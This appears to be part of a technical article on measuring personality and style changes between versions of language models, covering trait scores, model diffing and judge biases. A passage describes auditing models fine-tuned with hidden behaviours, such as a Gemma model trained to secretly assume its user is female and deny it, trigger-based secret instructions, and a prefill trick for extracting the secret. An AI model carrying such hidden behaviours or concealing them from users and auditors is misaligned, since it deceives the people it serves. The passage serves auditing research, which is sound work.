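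Comparing each model with the same reference saves work when there are many models. Ten models need ten comparisons with GPT-4o, but 45 with each other. For two successive versions, a reference saves little. All the new judgments for the paper by Findeis and colleagues cost slightly less than $150, and a direct comparison can reuse responses the researchers have already collected.

### Rating each response on a scale

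Pointwise scores, such as friendliness ratings from 1 to 10, need no reference model. Their averages can capture the size of a change, which strength can't. Suppose the older version scores 6 on every prompt, and the judge in the pairwise comparison picks no side when two responses are equally friendly:

| Newer version's scores | Change in average score | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 7 on every prompt | 1 | 1 |
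| 9 on every prompt | 3 | 1 |
| 6 on 90% of prompts, 1 on the rest | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Pointwise scores have their own weaknesses. If the older version already gets a 10 on most prompts, the newer one can't score higher on those prompts, however much friendlier it is. Scores may also change because a judge is stricter in one run than another, or because a new judge uses the scale differently.

Anthropic scores character traits this way when it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. For each model in the comparison, an investigator model conducts about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. It plays the user, can write the system prompt and simulate tools, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A judge, Claude Mythos 5, then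 scores the model's behavior out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, and Anthropic averages the scores.

Ten of these dimensions are character traits, including warmth, fun, condescension and "wet blanket" (an overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone). Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 on warmth, fun and wet blanket. It scored better on several others, such as supporting users' autonomy, though Claude Opus 5 was better still. These scores give some support to users who miss the old version's warmth, but the judge was one of the two versions compared.

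Anthropic ran a similar audit for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the results, gives approximate values read off the charts. All the models scored between 6.6 and 6.9 for warmth. For character drift, the loss of desirable traits during very long conversations, Mythos Preview scored about 1.025 and earlier models scored about 1.15 to 1.20. The scale starts at 1, so nearly every conversation must have received the lowest possible score. If the judge gave only ones and twos, Mythos Preview would have received a two in one conversation out of 40, compared with six to eight out of 40 for the earlier models. Drift would then be much rarer in Mythos Preview, even though the averages look almost the same.

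Anthropic's system card describes absolute pointwise scores as difficult to interpret and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models, although in principle a 6.8 for warmth would mean something by itself. The judge scores every conversation on every dimension that could apply, including conversations where the trait was unlikely to come up, so the averages partly reflect the mix of scenarios. Comparisons between models work only within one audit. The September audit added new scenarios, so a difference between April's warmth score and September's could come from the test instead of the model.

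The versions in such an audit also don't face identical conversations, because the investigator reacts to what each model says. One version may get a ruder simulated user than the other, and so have fewer chances to be warm. Averaging over thousands of investigations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if a version's own manner provokes the rudeness. But an investigation can run for many turns and show how a persona holds up over time, which the comparisons by Findeis and colleagues can't do because they use a single response to each prompt.

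Any fixed list of traits, including Anthropic's ten, can miss a change between versions. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found the new version's communication clearer than that of its predecessors, but clarity is not one of the ten traits.

### Turning a trait profile into one distance

The simplest way to turn a profile of $K$ strengths into a single persona distance is to average them without their signs:

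$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |s_k|$$

Dropping the signs keeps a rise in one trait from canceling a fall in another. It also makes the expected distance between two identical versions greater than zero, because random errors in either direction now add up. With 500 prompts, that distance is about 0.015 if the judge picks a side on each trait as often as it did on pairs from Chatbot Arena. The strengths reported by Findeis and colleagues give distances of 0.118 from GPT-4o to GPT-5-Chat, 0.142 to GPT-5.1-Chat and 0.124 to GPT-5.3-Chat, all far above 0.015.

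GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat are almost equally far from GPT-4o, but one is wordier and more heavily formatted than GPT-4o and the other is terser and plainer.

The average also depends on which traits are in the list. "Is more verbose" and "is more concise" are nearly opposites, and longer responses tend to have more headings and lists. When a version starts writing shorter answers, the scores for verbosity, concision and formatting all change, so the distance may count one change three times. Including five near-synonyms for "warmer" would likewise exaggerate any change in warmth.

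Findeis and colleagues checked for such overlaps by calculating kappa between the judge's verdicts on every pair of traits, using only the response pairs where both traits applied. As expected, conciseness was opposed to verbosity and structured formatting, and an avoidant tone went together with refusing to answer. More surprisingly, the response the judge rated more factually correct also tended to be more verbose, confident and structured, and to include more examples. Longer answers may really contain more correct facts, but the researchers point out that the judge's biases may exaggerate the link. In that case, an update that only made responses longer would also seem to make them more accurate.

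Merging traits that overlap can change the result. If the scores for verbosity, conciseness (with its sign reversed) and structured formatting count as one trait, with their average as its strength, the distances from GPT-4o become:

| Version | All 40 traits | Three traits merged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.142 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.124 | 0.103 |

On the full list, GPT-5.1-Chat looks farthest from GPT-4o, about 20% farther than GPT-5-Chat. After merging, the two are equally far from GPT-4o. The difference came entirely from counting shorter, plainer answers three times.

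The finding that ChatGPT is the least stable family holds up better. Without these three traits, its average gap falls from 0.26 to about 0.19, but this is still larger than Claude's and Gemini's, which fall from 0.13 to about 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

Merging by hand requires someone to decide which traits belong together. The Mahalanobis distance makes the correction automatically by using the correlations between traits:

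$$d_M = \sqrt{s^\top R^{-1} s}$$

Here $s$ is the list of strengths and $R$ is the table of correlations between the judge's verdicts on different traits. Suppose a version has a strength of −0.8 for verbosity and 0.8 for conciseness, and the two traits have a correlation of −0.9. The Euclidean length of this profile is 1.13, but the Mahalanobis distance is 0.82, close to the 0.8 that verbosity alone would give.

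The formula also magnifies unusual combinations. If the judge instead scored the version 0.8 on both "more verbose" and "more concise", the distance would be 3.6. The version might have a strange new style, such as short sentences in very long answers, but the judge could just as well have applied one of the traits inconsistently. With 40 traits and only a few hundred prompts, the estimated correlations will also contain errors, which the formula can magnify. Merging a few obvious groups of traits by hand is cruder, but any reader can check it.

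A third option is to replace overlapping traits with a few broad axes. Anthropic did this in a study of the values Claude expresses, reducing thousands of them to a handful of axes, each between two groups of values. One axis runs from emotional warmth to rigor. The axes separate successive versions. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 answers directly and stays close to the task, while Opus 4.7 more often warns of risks without being asked and questions the user's assumptions.

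But the four axes account for only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after controlling for things like the task and the user's own values. Two versions could therefore score the same on all four and still differ in many other ways. A single axis from warmth to rigor also can't show that a version has become both warmer and more rigorous, because the two changes move its score in opposite directions. Separate scores for warmth and rigor would show both changes.

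## Finding differences that no trait list names

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a change that few trait lists would include. When asked for a short story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's sex and name. A regular user might well notice this, but a judge looking for warmth or verbosity would not report it.

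Model diffing looks for differences between models without starting from a list of traits. Some methods examine a model's internals, but others need only the responses. In these, a language model reads pairs of responses and suggests what differs, and a judge then tests the suggestions. Besides using classifiers, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe differences between models' responses.

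### From response pairs to hypotheses

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected one response from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each pair of responses and listed the differences. Given the two egg answers, it might note that one opens with a compliment and ends by offering another tip.

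An encoder then turned each description into a vector, and a clustering algorithm grouped descriptions whose vectors were close together. The researchers had replaced the labels "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" could end up in the same cluster. Gemini summarized each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers assigned each hypothesis to the model named in most of the cluster's descriptions, and dropped the cluster if that model's share was below 65%. A judge then tested the hypotheses, first on the same pairs and then on 500 held-out prompts. The researchers gave it each pair in random order and did not tell it which model a hypothesis had been assigned to.

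The held-out prompts matter because this procedure would produce hypotheses even for two identical versions. Suppose it found 40 clusters, each with 20 descriptions that name either version at random. About ten of the clusters would pass the 65% rule by chance. On new prompts, those hypotheses would point to the right version only about half the time.

VibeCheck, a system by Dunlap and colleagues, works in rounds. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 response pairs in batches of five, proposes axes on which the models differ, and describes both ends of each axis. Two judges score every axis on other pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, it counts as a tie. The system drops axes on which the judges agree too little or on which the models' average score differs from zero by less than 0.05. A simple classifier then uses the remaining scores to predict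 which model wrote which response, and GPT-4o looks for new axes in the pairs the classifier got wrong.

The later rounds improved the classifier's accuracy. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, it had to tell Llama 3 70B's responses from those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. It was right 68.7% of the time with the axes from one round and 80.3% with those from three. Ten axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance gave 72.1%, so one round of discovery did worse than a ready-made list.

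Dunlap and colleagues also checked VibeCheck against a list of ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones, drawn from an earlier study with 200 annotators. VibeCheck found eight of them, although some of the matches are loose. For example, "includes disclaimers" counts as a match for "refuses to answer questions outside its knowledge". It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and that it took questions more literally than people did. A made-up fact can look just like a real one, so a model that only reads the responses may not notice it. VibeCheck can also produce different axes each time it runs, which makes it harder to track a product over several updates.

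Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, feed all the responses to a separate "reader" model. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the reader's internal activity into tens of thousands of mostly interpretable features, to record which features each response activates. Features that appear much more often in one model's responses than in the other's become hypotheses about how the two models differ.

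They applied this method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and looked for features that became more common with each generation. Responses increasingly mentioned trade-offs, and models from GPT-4.1 onward offered personalized follow-ups. Newer models also treated objects as if they were people more often, but only when asked to play a character. GPT-5 nearly always did so with those prompts. A search for steady increases will miss a feature that comes and goes, as verbosity did between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat.

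Jiang and colleagues found that their autoencoder method uncovered bigger differences than two methods that relied on language models alone, which also used two to eight times as many tokens. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and found it about as accurate as the autoencoder method. The two methods still produced different kinds of hypotheses. One hypothesis from the language-model method was that a model "uses tables", while the matching autoencoder hypothesis was that it produces more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. "Uses tables" is closer to what a user would say.

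### The frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis

For each held-out pair, the judge says which response fits a hypothesis $h$ better, or that neither does. The verdict $J$ is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. With $n$ pairs, Kempf and colleagues define

$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J = 1}{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}$$

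Frequency, which Feedback Forensics calls relevance, is how often the difference comes up. Accuracy is how reliably the difference identifies the right model when it comes up. Strength combines the two into one number.

Kempf and colleagues used these measures to compare two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025, and found previously undocumented differences. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable release tended toward continuous, conversational prose.

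Tables are easy to count, so the researchers could check the judge's results against a direct search, which found tables in 0.7% of the stable release's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The judge picked a response as fitting the table hypothesis in 57 of the 500 held-out pairs (11.4%), and 55 of those picks were the preview. The 11.4% and 13.9% don't measure quite the same thing, since the judge may pick neither response if both contain a table, but they are close enough to suggest that the judge's frequencies are roughly right for a feature this visible. Traits like tact can't be counted directly, so the judge's frequencies for them can't be checked this way.

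A broader hypothesis, that the preview structures its responses with headings and distinct sections, had a frequency of 87.4% but an accuracy of only 70.0%. On nearly a third of the pairs where the judge saw a difference, the stable release had more structure. Accuracy was generally lower for the two Gemini revisions than for models that researchers had deliberately altered. Hypotheses from the language-model method averaged 63.4% accuracy for Gemini and more than 87% for the altered models. Comparisons of ordinary updates will probably give results closer to 63.4%.

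### Rare changes hidden by an average

One of the altered models was a Qwen2.5-7B that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a kind of training that can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. Three hypotheses from the language-model method show how differently its changes score:

| The fine-tuned model... | Frequency | Accuracy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives much shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
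| makes up or misstates facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

Harmful advice came up in only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge attributed it to the fine-tuned model every time. The chance of that happening by guessing is less than one in 100,000. This is the most serious of the three changes, yet it has by far the lowest strength. VibeCheck's cutoff of 0.05 would have removed it from the results.

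An average distance hides such a change in the same way. Suppose two versions' responses are usually 0.20 apart, no farther than two responses from the same version. On 3.4% of prompts, the newer version gives dangerous advice, and the distance there rises to 0.60. The average is then

$$0.966 \times 0.20 + 0.034 \times 0.60 \approx 0.214$$

An update that slightly reworded every response could raise the average by the same 0.014. Energy distance would remove the 0.20 that comes from sampling, but if it is averaged over prompts, the dangerous answers still count for only 3.4% of the result.

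With the real Qwen model, the average distance would probably have been large, but for another reason. Its average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A researcher might reasonably have attributed the whole change to length and stopped looking.

Listing the embedding distance between the two versions' responses to each prompt, then reading the pairs that are farthest apart, helps find differences that no trait list names. This won't always work, because "put all your savings into one stock" and "don't put all your savings into one stock" may lie close together in embedding space. A model judge given both responses is more likely to detect the difference.

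The 3.4% also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. The autoencoder method produced a broader version that covers advice that is counterintuitive, potentially harmful or against common practice. The judge found it in 17.2% of pairs, with 96.5% accuracy. Neither percentage is simply the rate at which the model gives harmful advice.

Averages can hide differences in other kinds of measurement too. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared models by the probabilities they assign to existing texts. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. *BehaviorBox* still found specific differences between them, such as in how well each predicted certain formatting or sentence structures.

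Some changes are too rare to appear in the sample. If a new version does something strange in one response out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet it would happen about 100,000 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from the prompts in a small test that are most likely to trigger the behavior. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries.

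In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts and repeat, tracking how unlikely each stage was. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the final behavior has a probability of about one in 1,000. These probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, so they do not show how often real users would encounter the behavior. Both methods also need someone to name the behavior first, so they can show how rare a known problem is but cannot show that an update has introduced a new one.

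### An assumption that rarely reached the responses

Both methods failed Kempf and colleagues' third test. The test used a version of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had fine-tuned, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Both methods correctly reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, which were side effects of the training, but neither found the assumption about the user's gender.

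The training had worked, since the fine-tuned model did assume the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding. But a model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out this assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each of these from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Judges found the assumption in less than 7% of responses from either model, with no significant difference between the two. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

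The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two responses about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. Better judging alone would hardly have solved the problem, because the assumption was so rare in the responses.

One remedy is to let the investigator write its own prompts. Google DeepMind's agent can question both models for up to ten turns, following up on anything that looks odd. When one model was secretly instructed to answer short prompts in French, the agent identified the habit and roughly what triggered it. But when the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained, one run ended with an unrelated finding about how the models described themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested investigators on 56 models with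 hidden behaviors and likewise found that the most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts.

Google DeepMind's agent also missed the fine-tuned model's assumption that the user is female. It could have tested for this by asking about wedding clothes, but it reported plainer formatting and shorter answers instead. The researchers attribute this to the test model, whose side effects were more noticeable than the trained behavior. They may be right, but a real update can also change several things at once, and the most noticeable change may not be the most important.

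The same limit applies to embeddings, word counts, classifiers and trait scores. If two versions respond alike to every prompt in the test, all of these measures will give a distance of about zero, even if the versions respond differently to other prompts. A low score is evidence only about the kinds of prompts in the test. When users complain about a change in one area, such as how a model talks about their health, the test needs prompts from that area.

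*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next tokens. Some providers share these probabilities for the most likely tokens, so researchers can sometimes use them as well as the responses. They could reveal a shift too small to change the sampled text. But when Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens whose probabilities differed most between the two Gemini revisions, they mainly found differences in formatting, such as one revision using a heading where the other used bold type.

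Access to a model's internals did help with the female-user assumption. An auditor model identified the user's supposed gender more often when Cywiński and colleagues gave it information from inside the fine-tuned model. But the most effective techniques needed no internal access. When the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor guessed correctly from the continuation more than 90% of the time. The auditor had been told that there was a secret about gender and had only two options, whereas someone comparing two versions of a model usually has no such hint.

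## Length, formatting and order effects on model judges

A model judge may rate a response as warmer because it is longer, has more formatting or comes first. Suppose an update makes a model end its answer about boiled eggs with a paragraph on how to store them. The new version is wordier, which is a real change of manner, but the storage advice doesn't make it warmer. If the judge still rates the longer answer as warmer, the trait scores will show an increase in both wordiness and warmth, and a version that had really become both could get the same scores.

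Nearly all the evidence on these errors comes from studies in which a model picks the better response. It applies to judgments of traits only by analogy.

### How much judges favor length and formatting

The cleanest test is to give a judge two responses with the same content. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* with factual answers, some of which had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no information. GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate answer every time, and it also picked markdown formatting over plain text every time. But it penalized obvious filler, so it favored apparent substance rather than length itself.

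The preference for elaborate answers varies between judges. Xu and colleagues estimated how much elaboration helped an answer with 15 judges, using answers whose quality was unrelated to how elaborate they were. The coefficient was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored terser answers (−0.50). The results for the strongest judges rest on only one to three sets of answers each, so they are weak evidence that those judges have no bias.

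*Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that Gemini and Llama judges favored responses that had only been expanded, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favored the shorter ones. When the shorter response was a truncated copy, all the judges usually picked the complete one, as they should. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the judging for Findeis and colleagues, so a bias toward longer responses could have affected the trait scores they report.

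Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict these findings. They ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of response pairs with human verdicts, and correlated the difference in length between the two responses with each judge's verdict. No correlation reached 0.011. The highest was for GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborate answer in the study by Xu and colleagues.

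The two results are compatible because the MT-Bench responses also differ in quality. If the longer response in a pair is often the worse one, the verdicts of a judge that favors length can show almost no correlation with length. Pairs with equal content are therefore a better test of bias, while the MT-Bench result suggests that length doesn't dominate verdicts on ordinary pairs. Length also matters less when every response is short. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score responses that averaged 130 characters. Controlling for length changed the correlation with human scores only from 0.275 to 0.265 for one judge and from 0.340 to 0.364 for the other.

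People like longer responses too, so a judge's preference for length is not always a departure from human opinion. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each chose the better response. They then computed how strongly each group's choices favored a trait:

| Trait of the chosen response | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
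|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

If one response in every pair counts as more verbose, 0.38 means that GPT-4 Turbo chose it 69% of the time, compared with 65% or 66% for the experts. The gap is modest, and non-experts chose the more verbose response almost as often as the model did. The model's preferences on formatting and formality were stronger than those of any human group. Findeis and colleagues suggest that model judges may follow simpler rules than people do, and non-experts simpler rules than experts. These results measure preferences, so they don't show that GPT-4 Turbo would mistake longer responses for warmer ones.

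### Length control and style control

Researchers first corrected for length in leaderboards, where a model could rank higher by writing more. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, also a GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing a model's instructions could easily shift the results. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

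Their correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a verdict from several terms:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The $\theta$ terms stand for the model and the baseline, and $\ell$ for the lengths of their responses. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how closely the verdicts follow the length difference, and the tanh function keeps very large differences from counting much more than large ones. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. After the regression is fitted, setting the length difference to zero and averaging the predictions over all prompts gives an estimate of how often the model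 would win if both responses were equally long.

After the correction for length, the win rate was 41.9% for the concise responses and 51.6% for the detailed ones. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favored length more than the voters did.

The voters favored length as well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running Chatbot Arena, added four style features to the regression that ranks models from human votes. It measured the length difference as

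$$d = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

The two egg answers have 30 and 10 words, so the difference in length divided by the total is 20/40 = 0.5. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, about eight times the largest formatting coefficient (0.031, for lists). Correcting for these features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

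When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and a five-step tone label, assigned by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Controlling for length and formatting lowered the coefficient for a very positive tone from 0.042 to 0.029, which removed about a third of the tone's apparent appeal. This doesn't show that the tone labels were wrong, since cheerful responses may really be longer.

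### A warmth gap that depends on length

The same regression works for a trait. For two versions of a model, it can be as simple as

$$P(\text{newer judged warmer}) = \operatorname{logistic}(\alpha + \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the length difference, positive if the newer version's response is longer. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how closely the warmth verdicts follow length, and $\alpha$ measures the warmth gap that remains when both responses are equally long.

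Suppose a judge compares 500 response pairs and always picks a side. In these invented results, responses count as matched if their lengths are within 10% of each other:

| Newer version's response | Pairs | Newer judged warmer | Older judged warmer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| longer | 360 | 270 | 90 | 0.50 |
| matched | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| shorter | 40 | 10 | 30 | −0.50 |
| all pairs | 500 | 330 | 170 | 0.32 |

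There is no gap in warmth among the matched pairs, although the overall strength of 0.32 makes the newer version look clearly warmer. When the newer version wrote less, the judge called the older one warmer three times out of four.

The regression gives the same result. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $d$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The newer version wins 75%, 50% and 25% of the pairs, and the regression fits these rates exactly with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1.10$. The strength at equal length is $2 \times \operatorname{logistic}(0) - 1 = 0$. If the newer version had won 75% of the pairs in every row, $\alpha$ would be 1.10 and $\beta$ would be 0, and length could not explain the gap.

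Matching is easier to follow than a regression, but it discards most of the data. With 100 matched pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20, so a modest difference in warmth could still exist. There may also be very few pairs to match when one version is much wordier, as the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was. A regression would still give an estimate in that case, but mainly by extrapolating.

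Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. In the example, this gives the average of 0.50 and −0.50, which is again zero. But the 40 pairs in the smaller group together count as much as the 360 in the larger one, so a few odd verdicts there could shift the result.

A regression can also wrongly attribute other differences between responses to their length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters but left intact those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident if a new version refused more requests. Refusals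 are often short and cool in tone, and the regression might attribute the coolness to length.

### Length as a nuisance or as part of the persona

An obvious objection to all these corrections is that they remove part of the persona. In the egg example, the newer answer is 20 words longer than the older one, and the ten words that give the compliment and offer a peeling trick are most of what makes it friendlier. Sympathy, encouragement and follow-up questions all take up space, so a version that becomes warmer will usually become longer too. Estimating how warm it would be at the old length can therefore leave out some of the added warmth.

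Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the response, which in turn affects the verdict. They want to measure only the model's direct effect. This makes sense for a leaderboard, because developers can lengthen responses without improving them. But for persona, the indirect effect may be what users notice, since they read responses at their actual length.

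But the objection assumes that the judge is right about the longer responses, which the table above can't show. The table would look the same whether the newer version expressed more warmth when it wrote more or the judge mistook length for warmth. Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result for quality. Suppose a long answer has an apparent quality of 3 and a short one 2. Their true qualities may be 3 and 2, with an unbiased judge, or both may be 2, with a judge that adds a point for length. The probability of each verdict would be the same in both cases. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about which explanation was right, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help.

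The regression with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only partly solves this problem. Because it has one term for the version instead of one for each response, it can estimate $\beta$ from how verdicts vary with length. But it can't determine how much of $\beta$ comes from the judge's mistake and how much from real warmth in the longer responses.

Whether a correction for length helps therefore depends on what length correlates with in the data. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the worse answer has superficial appeal. In one group of pairs, the judge chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although it was better in only 13% of them. A correction for length and formatting, fitted using human verdicts, raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On a set of news summaries, however, people rated the longer ones higher, and correcting for length without human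 labels lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 0.52 to 0.43. Warmth may well correlate with length too, as people's ratings did for the summaries, in which case a full correction would remove some real warmth from the scores.

A report should give the strength both over all pairs and at equal length, along with the word counts. In the example, the warmth strength is 0.32 over all pairs and 0.00 at equal length. Readers could then see that the apparent change in warmth comes with the change in length, without having to assume that it is real or an error. Conversely, if a version becomes much terser and slightly kinder, its warmth strength might be zero over all pairs but positive at equal length.

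Finding out which explanation is right takes a different experiment. Xu and colleagues measured the bias by writing the same content at two lengths, so any preference between the two had to come from the judge. For warmth, a researcher could add useful but emotionally neutral sentences to the older version's responses until they were as long as the newer version's, then ask the judge whether the original or the lengthened text is warmer. If it picked the lengthened text 75% of the time, length alone could account for the result in the first row of the table. If it picked each about equally often, the result would more likely come from what the newer version wrote.

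None of these studies ran that experiment on a trait. The closest evidence comes from Findeis and colleagues, who found that verdicts on verbosity and factual correctness overlapped, though the judge's biases may have exaggerated the overlap. Their ChatGPT scores show that friendliness verdicts don't depend on length alone, since GPT-5.3-Chat was usually terser than GPT-4o but was judged slightly friendlier.

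### The order of the responses

Order effects are easier to deal with, because one can swap two responses without changing their wording. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If Flash never called a tie, its 12.5-point gap means that its verdict changed with the order on at least a quarter of the pairs.

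Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, so they gave nearly the same verdicts each time they judged a pair in the same order.

The direction of the effect also varies. In the study by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-chat strongly favored the second response and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first. Order also affects people. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters in a new type of comparison favored the model on the left, and Arena added a term to its regression to correct for this.

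The effect on a trait score can be large. Suppose that in 500 pairs, the judge finds the newer version warmer on 200 and the older one warmer on 100, whatever the order. On the other 200, it picks whichever response comes first:

| Order of the responses | Wins | Losses | Ties | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newer always first | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| newer always second | 200 | 300 | 0 | −0.20 |
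| random, on average | 300 | 200 | 0 | 0.20 |
| both orders | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0.20 |

A fixed order can triple the score or reverse its sign. In the last row, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck uses this rule, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it.

Randomizing the order, as Findeis and colleagues did, gives the same strength on average with half as many judge calls. But it makes 200 verdicts random, which adds a standard error of about 0.03 to the score. It also hides how often order determined the verdict. With random order, relevance is 1.00 and kappa is 0.20, so the judge appears to detect a difference in every pair, with its verdicts split on the direction. With both orders, relevance is 0.60 and kappa is 0.33, which describes the pairs more accurately. The distinction matters most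 for close pairs, which successive versions of a model may often produce.

The figures for Flash and the other judges again come from questions about quality. Order might matter more for a vague trait such as "more empathetic" than for "uses more emojis", which the judge can verify directly in the text. Researchers can check this for each trait by counting how many verdicts change when they swap the order of the responses.

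Judging responses in both orders doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer response is still longer when it comes second. Xu and colleagues tested biased judges on answers whose length was unrelated to their quality. With the verdicts from both orders combined, the judges found 61% of the best answers, the same share as without the swap. Correcting for length as well raised the share to 85%.

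## Judges that favor their own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own responses more than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward responses by other models from the judge's family, as when a Claude judge favors another Claude model. Both could distort a comparison of versions, because developers often use one of their own models as the judge. In Anthropic's September audit, for example, Claude Mythos 5 scored its own successor.

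### Telling bias from quality

A judge that keeps choosing its own responses may be right that they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but its answers also came first in 69% of all the rankings, so most of the other judges evidently agreed that they were the best.

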